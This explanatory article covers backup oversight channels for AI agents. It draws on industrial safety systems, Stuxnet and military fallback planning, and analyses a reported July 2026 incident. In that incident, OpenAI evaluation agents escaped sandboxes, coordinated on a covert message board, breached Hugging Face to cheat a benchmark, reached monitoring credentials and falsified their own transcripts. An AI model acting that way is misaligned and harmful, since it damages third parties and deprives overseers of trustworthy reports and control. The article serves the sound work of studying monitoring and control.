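# Fallback oversight channels for AI systems when primary monitoring is compromised

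## What is a fallback oversight channel?

A fallback oversight channel is a second way for people to see what an AI system is doing, change its behavior, or stop it, kept for when their usual channel fails or they no longer trust it. Other industries have used similar backups for decades. A chemical plant, for example, has one set of instruments to run the process and a separate, rarely used set to shut it down. The issue arose in AI when models began working as agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often for hours with nobody watching.

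An oversight channel is any path that carries information from an AI system to people, or instructions from people to the system. The primary channel is the one operators rely on during normal operation.

### How people watch and steer an agent today

An agent works in a loop. The underlying model writes out some reasoning, issues a tool call (such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message), receives the result and repeats. Software can save all of this in a log. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing. *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the same institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight by time into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. If nobody reads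 the log until something has gone wrong, it can help only with the investigation.

AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers leave most of the reading to monitors. These programs, often AI models themselves, check an agent's actions or written reasoning and raise alarms. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies, and developers often build them from their own internal models. In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, the monitoring system responds to an alarm by either halting the agent itself or passing the case to a person. Under the rules in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alerts page researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity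 behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A permission check comes earlier in the loop, between the tool call and its execution. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users originally approved risky calls one by one. Since August 2026, the default on most individual and team plans has been a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without going through the classifier. Most other calls go to a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about any call the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls but none of the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to allow a call. In tests of an early version,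 the two passes together blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

Anthropic made the change because human approval had become habitual. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

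Another fallback channel is the stop command, which may be a button, a way of killing the process or the withdrawal of the agent's credentials. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found a pause or stop function for 20. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

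### Sensing channels and command channels

Logs, monitors and alerts are sensing channels, which show people what the system is doing. A stop command is a command channel, which lets people change what the system does. A permission check is both, because it reads an action and can block it.

Suppose an agent's operators lose their monitors but keep the stop command. They can still end the run, but they don't know when they should. They must either let the agent continue unwatched or stop it on suspicion and risk a spurious stop, a shutdown when nothing was wrong. If the monitors work but the stop command doesn't, the operators can see what is happening and tell others. For example, they can warn the people whose systems the agent is reaching or ask the owner of the servers to cut it off. But the agent continues to do damage while they look for another way to stop it.

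Some products already come with one channel but not the other. Staufer and colleagues found that in five of 30 agents, users could not easily intervene once a task had started. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a usage limit.

Operators can prepare for a loss of signal on either path by setting a fail-safe default, the state a system enters on its own when it receives no valid signal. For example, an agent might pause whenever its monitor stops responding. Most failures don't cut off the signal, so they don't trigger the default.

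### Five kinds of compromise

A channel is compromised when operators can no longer rely on it. It may be lost, degraded, blind, disregarded or falsified.

A lost channel carries nothing. For example, the connection that sends an agent's log to its operators may drop, so the screen stops updating. Operators can usually notice this unaided because they expect regular updates. They get no such sign when the channel is normally idle, as with an alarm that sounds only when something is wrong or a stop command that nobody has used for months.

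A degraded channel still works, but with delays, gaps or more errors. Human reviewers, for example, can become less accurate during a session. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Operators may well notice a slow feed or a gap in a log, but they will not notice a tired reviewer, because that reviewer's approvals look the same as anyone else's. Anthropic could measure the decline only because it had planted commands and knew the right answer for each.

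A blind channel works as intended but does not cover the place where the event happens. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had got into real computer systems. It found three, which are described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but missed a fourth, from January. SecurityWeek reported that the search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but not a separate batch, which the company found only in August while compiling material for an outside investigator. Operators cannot detect blindness from the channel itself, because a monitor pointed at the wrong place produces the same output as one with nothing to report.

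A disregarded channel delivers a true warning, but nobody acts on it. According to CyberScoop, a monitoring tool flagged activity on June 27, before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but the run continued. In such cases the operators already have the information but fail to respond to it, so correcting the failure usually takes a colleague, an auditor or a rule written in advance.

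A falsified channel carries false signals that look genuine. Commands can be falsified as well as readings, so command channels need authentication, which proves that a message comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered it on the way. Operators cannot notice a good forgery unless they have something else to compare it with.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented case of falsified readings comes from Natanz, the uranium-enrichment plant in Iran that the malicious software Stuxnet attacked in the late 2000s. The plant's thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges broke so often that it had a Cascade Protection System, which isolated centrifuges in trouble and released excess gas pressure.

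Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found two quite different attacks in the code. The earlier one targeted the protection system, and this single intrusion took over both sensing and command while both appeared to work normally. It sat between the sensors and the legitimate program on the controllers, recorded 21 seconds of ordinary readings, and played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The control room screens and the alarm software also received the loop, so the software had nothing to react to. The legitimate program kept running on the false readings, but its commands to the valves no longer had any effect.

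The later attack on rotor speeds, which made Stuxnet famous, was cruder, as Langner points out. It suspended the legitimate program for up to an hour, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stayed at their last normal values. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so the frozen values would have looked right on any display that read from that memory. Popular accounts usually mistakenly attribute the recorded readings to this attack.

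The staff had another sensing channel, although nobody had designed it as one. The later attack slowed the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped them up again. Langner thinks experienced staff in the hall could have heard these changes if they had taken off their ear protection. The noise came straight from the rotors, so software on the controller could not fake it. Engineers call this kind of channel out-of-band, meaning that it runs over equipment, networks and credentials that the supervised system does not use.

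Stuxnet's workings are better understood than the damage it did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. But ten percent of centrifuges of this type could fail each year anyway, so a run of broken machines did not by itself indicate sabotage.

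### What does not count as a fallback

Operators often run two monitors side by side. Anthropic describes its action classifier and monitors of written reasoning as complementary, since a model that conceals its reasoning may still trip a rule about actions, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intent in its reasoning. In routine use, the second monitor makes the primary channel more accurate. It is a fallback only if it would still run, and its alerts would still reach someone, if the first one failed.

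A backup copy of the same monitor provides redundancy, which means having more than one channel able to do the job. The copy helps if the original's server crashes, but if the original misjudges an action, the copy will most likely misjudge it too. Engineers call this common-cause failure, the failure of several channels from one shared cause. The usual remedy is diversity, which means making the channels differ in design, maker, staff or the quantity they measure.

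Claude Code has something closer to a real fallback. It goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But a classifier that had stopped blocking anything would never trigger this switch. User approval also caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. A user interrupted after a string of blocks may well look harder than a tester fifty prompts into a session, but the study did not measure that.

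Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, define kill switches as systems that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to ongoing harm. By this definition, a kill switch is only a command channel. They point out that to use one, somebody has to know where the incident is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and, afterwards, whether it worked. Most of that knowledge has to come through a sensing channel, so if the primary one misses the incident or carries falsified data, the switch may go unused.

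### Keeping safety separate from control

Refineries and chemical plants have the most settled answer to these problems. They distinguish the control system, which keeps the process within its normal limits, from the protection system, which acts only when the process leaves its safe limits and brings the plant to a safe state. HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, wants protection systems to be "sufficiently independent" of control systems. If the two share a power supply, a wiring route or maintenance procedures, the plant has to define how it still achieves independence. Nuclear regulation also separates the two. Criterion 24 of the US design criteria for nuclear power plants, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, is titled "Separation of Protection and Control Systems".

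The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide for plant owners, gives five reasons to keep the safety system separate from the control system. Separation makes it less likely that one fault disables both. It lets engineers change the control system, which they do far more often, without touching the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to validate and to secure against intruders, and reduces the analysis needed to show that the whole arrangement is sound.

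Separation also varies in degree. In an air-gapped design, the two systems share no network, workstation or processor, and often come from different suppliers. An interfaced design adds a simple data link. An integrated design puts both systems on a shared network, sometimes with a single engineering workstation for both, and a common design runs both functions in the same controller. The association found that integrated designs were increasingly prevalent and common designs were still rare. It warned that security risks grow with integration and that one team may end up engineering and maintaining both systems. A monitor that a developer builds from its own model and runs on the same cloud as the agent would sit towards the common end of this scale. Calling something a protection system does not make it secure, since Stuxnet's earlier attack took over the protection system itself.

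Plants also estimate how often a human operator will fail. In a well-designed system, HSE assumes that an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten when it is needed, or one time in a hundred if the design, training and monitoring are exceptional. Anthropic's testers failed more than eight times in ten. The comparison is not quite fair, because a plant's safety alarm should stand out from all others and come with a simple written response, while the testers met one bad command in a stream of harmless ones. Still, the difference suggests how much a human channel's reliability depends on the conditions in which people work.

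Three questions decide whether a fallback is worth having for an AI system. The first is whether it is independent enough to survive whatever disabled the primary channel. The second is whether it is rehearsed, since idle equipment can break without anyone knowing. HSE notes that when a safety system has little ability to diagnose its own faults, its integrity depends critically on the interval between proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden faults. The third question is when operators should trust the fallback over the primary. A precedence rule would settle this by fixing in advance which channel people obey when the two disagree, but AI developers have had little agreement to build on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system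 should trigger an emergency response at all.

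## What did the July 2026 OpenAI incident show about backup oversight?

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen warning signs since late May.

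The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks looked for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face to search for material that would help them pass.

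OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It had also switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. This left OpenAI to fall back on a general cybersecurity tool, which watched networks and accounts, and on whatever its staff happened to notice.

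### Warnings in May, June and July

The first signal came from an internal team at OpenAI. In mid-May, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that they used to install software, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet through the service. Around that time, the team saw an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team in its August 26 technical report or explain what the team did with the information. The leaders who would later handle the incident did not have that information.

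On June 27, the cybersecurity tool raised an alert about a sweep of the internal network. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but perhaps the staff expected agents in a hacking test to produce alarming traffic. The responders seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before.

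The third warning came by accident, when the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service without the weakness they had found, and reported it to the vendor.

The repair cut the agents off only briefly. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though the June 27 responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders treated the event as a software flaw and did not ask why the agents had exploited it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon.

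All three signals reached someone at OpenAI. In May, the people who had the information apparently could not stop a run. In June, the on-call staff had the information and a say in the decision, but judged that the run could continue. In July, the responders acted, but with incomplete information.

### Hugging Face as an unplanned channel

OpenAI's account lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, a period that includes the entire attack on Hugging Face. The agents first extracted credentials from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday, July 11. That afternoon they ran their own commands on one of the company's servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

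Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and a correlation between several of them exposed the break-in. The correlation seems to have come late. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze of a later Hugging Face report, states that several layers of security tools produced signals, but nothing raised their severity as it should have. The attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

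The security team at Hugging Face, the victim, served as an unplanned external monitoring channel for OpenAI. The team used its own company's staff and equipment, so a gap in OpenAI's monitoring could not stop it from detecting the agents. But it could detect them only once an attack was under way, and Hugging Face did not know whom to warn. In its public disclosure on July 16, the company described an autonomous system that worked from many short-lived sandboxes and appeared to use security-research software, and said it did not know which model was behind the attack.

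In response to the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The description of the break-in fitted OpenAI's own evaluation fairly well, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have considered that the company might be the source.

### The alert of July 19

OpenAI finally found the answer through an alert about a different intrusion. After the Hugging Face attack ended, agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity involving account permissions there at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

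Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the cybersecurity tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI does not report that they used the sensor credentials to interfere with the tool. But the tool was by then within their reach, and OpenAI had no reasoning monitors on these runs to take its place.

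On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified OpenAI's role by comparing records. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

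OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20, but stopping all use of the research model took longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, but later found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29. A stop command reaches only the copies that operators know about, and OpenAI's inventory was incomplete.

### When the forensic tools refused

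Hugging Face needed a fallback of its own during the investigation. It first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions with commercial language models accessed over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

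Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. The model also helped decode material the agents had scrambled. A plain search of the logs had recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

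The company advises others to vet such a model before they need it. Hugging Face could improvise because working with open models is its business, while a hospital or a bank might have lost days. A subscription to a second commercial model might not have helped, since another provider's filters could block the same material. That would be a common-cause failure despite the different providers.

### Logs as evidence

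Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs it recovered on an outside machine that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face then checked these against its own platform's logs, which was important because some of the agents had been trying to falsify their records.

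This finding comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

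OpenAI set the dates that the METR and Redwood investigators could examine, agreed seven questions with them in advance and could redact non-public information from their report. The investigators could not query the research model that drove the attack. The events of May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were out of scope. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the investigators did not test OpenAI's account of who received which alert and what those people decided.

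Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in altering their own records. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool this scorer rather than a person. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false entries that showed the agent running one command when a different one had run. All of these false entries were small, obvious tests.

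Some agents also tried to delete log files inside their own sandboxes. This did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which did not come from those files, and the investigators found no case in which an agent successfully edited a transcript afterwards. Keeping the main copy of a log where the agent cannot write to it is therefore useful, but it does not protect against the false commands, because the agent falsified the event before anything recorded it. Stuxnet's recorded readings worked in much the same way. Other parts of the transcripts revealed the deception, because the agents had left their written reasoning alone and the steps they took to set up the deception remained visible.

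OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. The statement may not cover the evaluations, since it appears in a discussion of training. Alternatively, the monitors may use a different record from the one the investigators received.

More subtle tampering could have escaped notice. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Using a model to investigate its own copies risks error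 correlation, in which the model and its copies are wrong about the same cases.

### The 30-minute rule and other changes

OpenAI has since adopted the principle that several independent controls should protect each part of its security. High-risk runs now have two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that a failure of the first should not compromise the second. OpenAI also requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

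The monitors now feed a paging system, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. They may end the experiment, and should pause it unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Round-the-clock cover looks sensible because June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, though OpenAI does not say that thin staffing slowed its response.

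The rule requires whoever wants to continue a run to justify doing so. In June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. A pause within half an hour of the July 19 alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision in June. That alert was accurate, and the responders knew what had caused it but did not think it serious enough to stop the run. OpenAI has not explained whether an accurate alert about tolerated behavior counts as a false positive. If it does, staff could make the same decision again. The published rule covers alerts from the reasoning monitors, but the June and July 19 alerts came from the cybersecurity tool. OpenAI is working on escalation triggers that would include security signals. How readily an alert should stop a run also depends on how disruptive unnecessary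 stops would be.

OpenAI is also building a fail-safe that automatically terminates an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. This would help if an engineer slept through a page, but it would not have helped in June, when the staff responded and let the run continue.

Two other OpenAI plans address problems from July. A company-wide tool would find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or type of test, which should make a running copy harder to overlook. A set of rules would specify who can stop a run and who must approve a restart. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after the July repair, so a stricter decision about restarting might have prevented the attack. For now, these measures are mostly self-imposed, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's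 reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitors had been running, they would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some of this is easy to believe, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Even a mediocre monitor could have flagged the note in which one agent wrote that they were attacking a third party with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized."

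OpenAI got a similar result when it tested the automatic reviewer in its Codex coding product, a model that checks risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript from the incident. This suggests that the main problem in July was coverage, since OpenAI had tools that could recognize the behavior but had not used them on these runs.

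The claim about timing is weaker. OpenAI made it after studying the incident and acknowledges using what it learned to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behavior. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the monitors recognize a known case than of how they would handle a new one. OpenAI does not specify which action would have triggered the page or how many false alarms the same settings would produce. The number of false alarms matters because staff who receive too many pages stop taking them seriously.

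The breach came two weeks after the June 27 alert and more than six weeks after the sightings in May. Even a day's notice would be enough if staff followed the 30-minute rule. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Paging the security team earlier would have given it another chance to stop the evaluation, but its on-call staff had already investigated one alert and advised letting the run continue.

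## How do armed forces keep command when their main links fail?

During the July attack, OpenAI's fallback was whatever tool or person happened to notice something. Armed forces plan their fallbacks in advance because they expect an enemy to attack their communications. The US Army usually uses a PACE plan, which lists four channels in the order people should try them: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Police forces, fire services and other public agencies now use the same format.

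The case for four channels rather than two rests on past failures. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) blames several disasters on failed backup communications. At Arnhem in 1944, radio failures isolated the British troops at the bridge. In 1991, Bravo Two Zero, a British special forces patrol in Iraq, lost both satellite and high-frequency radio. At Nasiriyah in 2003, American forces fired on their own side after FM radio and satellite links failed. In the two later cases, the troops had a second kind of link that also failed.

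### Who writes a PACE plan

Under the US Army's senior manual on communications, *Signal Support to Operations* (2019), each part of an operation, such as intelligence, artillery or supply, writes its own communications plan, and the signal staff explain what equipment is available and what it can do. *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also recommends that users and technicians plan together, because technicians working alone may forget how a backup changes everyone's work, and users may miss its technical limits.

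The Army wants a plan for backup communications to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. A plan is feasible if the unit has enough working equipment for every step, and acceptable if setting up a backup won't disrupt the operation. It is suitable if the backups can carry what the commander needs to send, and distinguishable if no backup depends on whatever has just failed. For example, internet telephony is a poor backup for a data network. A complete plan specifies the trigger for each switch to the next backup.

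Planners can easily choose backup channels that depend on the same equipment or medium as the primary. CISA describes a plan that lists email, Facebook and text messages as three levels when all of them use the same phone and data connection. The Army manual's sample plan has a similar mistake. Its artillery column goes from voice over VHF (very high frequency) radio to digital messages over VHF radio, although a page earlier the manual advises switching to a different medium if VHF fails. The State of Indiana's *Communications PACE Planning Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)*, a template for local agencies, requires entirely different devices only for the contingency and emergency tiers, so an agency that follows it could lose its primary and alternate channels together.

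The emergency tier can be a procedure instead of equipment, such as going back to the last place where the radio worked or meeting at an agreed grid reference. This works without any message because everyone already knows where to go. CISA adds that some organizations can't afford four channels and may have to treat the last tier as having no communications, and that they should plan for this too.

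### Why each step carries less

A PACE plan usually moves from complicated technology to simple technology, in the hope that simple equipment will be more reliable. The simpler methods carry less information. Someone who normally emails photos and documents may first fall back on the telephone, which carries only speech. High-frequency radio, further down the list, transmits data much more slowly than the primary links. At the bottom, a runner may deliver a handwritten note.

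Links with less capacity take more human work. Someone has to write the message out, someone else may have to transmit it, and a third person has to copy it down at the other end. The organization may also need to call in staff to operate the backup equipment. When replies are slow, asking about a vague message delays urgent work, so CISA recommends standard forms that prompt the sender to supply everything the first time.

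Operators of an AI agent would face the same loss of detail. They might normally have its written reasoning, a record of every tool call, and monitors. A fallback might show them only how much network traffic the agent's servers are sending, or whether the servers are running. That could be enough to act on, but only if they have decided beforehand how to respond to each reading.

### When to move down the list

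People need to agree in advance on what triggers a change of channel because they can't easily discuss it over a channel that has failed. The Army manual makes this point about jamming, in which an enemy transmits on a frequency to drown out other signals. Operators may find it difficult to coordinate a move to a new frequency during an attack, so they all need to know when to switch.

Jamming can also be hard to notice. A subtle jamming signal makes no sound in the receiver, so everything may seem normal to the operator even though no friendly messages are getting through. Operators often assume that the radio is faulty. One remedy is to schedule regular check-ins, so that a missed one alerts the operator to a possible problem.

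The *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)*, a 2025 example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, shows how specific a plan can be. It uses check-ins and has separate lists for a division's command, artillery, reconnaissance, supply, medical evacuation and airspace control. For command messages between the division and its brigades, each tier has its own equipment, permitted content and authentication.

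| Tier | Equipment | Permitted content | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Shared online rooms in the Army's command software | Orders, shared maps, graphics and files under 1 MB | Encryption banner and an eight-character token |
| Alternate | Satellite terminal that transmits in windows of 30–60 seconds | Metadata only, no free text | Satellite banner token and a two-word challenge and response |
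| Contingency | Link 16 (a military data link), low-orbit satellites or a masked cellular connection | Positions and mission metadata | Link 16 encryption and the sender's node ID |
| Emergency | High-frequency radio, courier or liaison officer | Paper orders, one line long if a runner carries them | Unit stamp or ink signature, and an oral password |

A brigade can't send free text in the middle two tiers, so it can report positions but can't discuss a plan. The emergency tier allows written orders again, but only as fast as a courier can carry them.

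Everyone checks in on the primary channel every 15 minutes and switches automatically to the alternate after missing two checks in a row. If the link fails completely, the switch happens within 15 to 30 minutes, depending on when the next check is due. Users must also switch if the primary channel loses more than half of all data packets for 10 minutes. They move from the alternate to the contingency tier after more than 45 minutes without a satellite window. Network staff record every switch and the reason for it.

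Several triggers concern trust rather than a lost signal. Users leave the primary after an alarm about forged satellite-navigation signals, and leave the alternate if a cellular node is compromised. If someone forges encrypted traffic, or a token fails twice, they shift to the emergency tier. The card doesn't explain this jump, but an enemy who has broken one electronic system may well have broken others, and a runner with a stamped piece of paper doesn't depend on any of them.

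When an artillery fire mission arrives by voice or on paper, a miniature drone checks the target and blinks once to confirm it or twice to call it off. This gives the crew a way to verify the target without relying on the message. If shells land in unexpected places, or coordinates drift by more than 100 meters, the division commander or executive officer can cut the digital link with allies. The unit then works by voice and paper until it has reviewed the incident.

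Indiana's template has a simpler rule, which is to return to the primary channel once it works again. That makes sense after a power cut, but after a break-in a channel can work and still be compromised, as OpenAI found when it restarted its evaluations in July.

### Links to nuclear forces

Nuclear forces have the most elaborate fallbacks, because an enemy might hope to win a war by destroying the links before anyone can use them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the US system has roughly 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space, and must work during and after an attack on the country. Harvey's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2024) lists the system's main tasks as detecting an attack and identifying its type, connecting the president with senior advisers, and carrying the president's decision to the forces. The first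 task needs sensing channels, and the last needs command channels.

The command channels differ in the paths and frequencies their signals use, as well as in equipment. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* describes radio waves that travel along the ground, others that bounce off the upper atmosphere, and relays on aircraft and satellites. The signals range from very low to extremely high frequencies. This variety helps because nuclear explosions disturb the atmosphere and affect some frequencies and paths far more than others. An aircraft can also take over from a ground station that an attack has destroyed.

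Submarines are the hardest to reach, because seawater blocks most radio signals. Very-low-frequency radio gets through the top few meters of the sea, so a submarine can listen without surfacing. But the channel is slow, and the transmitting antenna is far too large for a submarine to carry. The crew therefore can't use the channel to reply or to confirm that an order has arrived.

The president's decision therefore travels as an emergency action message, a short coded order that includes proof of its origin. Because the message is short, it can go out on every path, including the slowest, and headquarters can keep repeating it. Britain also has several layers of communication. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), an essay by a former submarine commander, describes multiple paths and frequencies, fallback systems and dedicated encryption, all meant to keep the prime minister in touch with the submarines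 at any time.

A system with many channels may still have no one looking after all of them. Harvey notes that reviews under Presidents Obama and Trump both found shortfalls in funding and governance. Defense Secretary James Mattis later made one officer, the head of US Strategic Command, responsible for overseeing the health of the whole system. An AI developer whose stop commands belong to several teams could have the same problem on a smaller scale.

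### Authentication on a fallback channel

A nuclear command system has to let the president authorize the use of weapons and also, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, "prevent unauthorized or accidental use." These aims conflict because each extra communication link makes a real order more likely to arrive but also gives an outsider another way to send a false one.

Authentication matters more on a fallback than on the primary because people seldom use the fallback and have little idea what its normal traffic looks like. They also turn to it when they are already confused and in a hurry. The fallback may be too slow for the questions that would expose an impostor, and it often has less room for a proof of identity. An enemy can also jam the well-protected channels until people move down the list to one that is easier to forge. The Army manual lists jamming among enemies' priorities,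 along with efforts to "deceptively enter radio networks."

The West Point card deals with this by requiring a different proof at each tier, so a stolen password for one channel does not give access to all the others. But users announce the eight-character token at the first check-in on the primary channel, where an intruder who was already listening might hear it. The link between the division and its theater headquarters lists the same kind of rolling token for authentication. To use that link, the intruder would also need the two-word challenge, which changes daily and which people carry on a pocket card.

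Even a genuine proof can mislead if someone records it and plays it back. The token lasts six hours, so a recording might work for the rest of that period. Stuxnet's recorded sensor readings were similarly convincing because they had all once been real. The usual defense is to include a value that changes with each message, such as a counter or the time, and to reject any message that repeats an old value.

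An enemy can also exploit stronger checks. The Army manual describes a jamming tone that imitates the start of an encrypted transmission and leaves every secure radio on the network stuck in receive mode. The card's trigger for forged traffic has a similar weakness, because an enemy who can't produce a convincing order might still send enough bad ones to make the whole division switch to paper and runners.

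For an AI system, how much proof is needed that a command is genuine depends on the command. A forged stop command is usually a nuisance, but a forged command to continue or restart could leave a dangerous agent running. An operator could let many people stop an agent after a light check, but require stronger proof from a few named people to restart it. The credentials for either command need to be stored where the agent can't read them, unlike the sensor credentials that OpenAI's agents reached in July.

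### What should silence mean?

Soldiers who hear nothing from headquarters may not know whether it has nothing to say, it has been destroyed, their radio is broken, or their receiver is jammed. Under the West Point card, soldiers who are uncertain should carry out the commander's intent within set limits, and must positively identify a target before firing. This relies on soldiers understanding what the commander wanted. Machines need a more exact rule, as do people with nuclear weapons.

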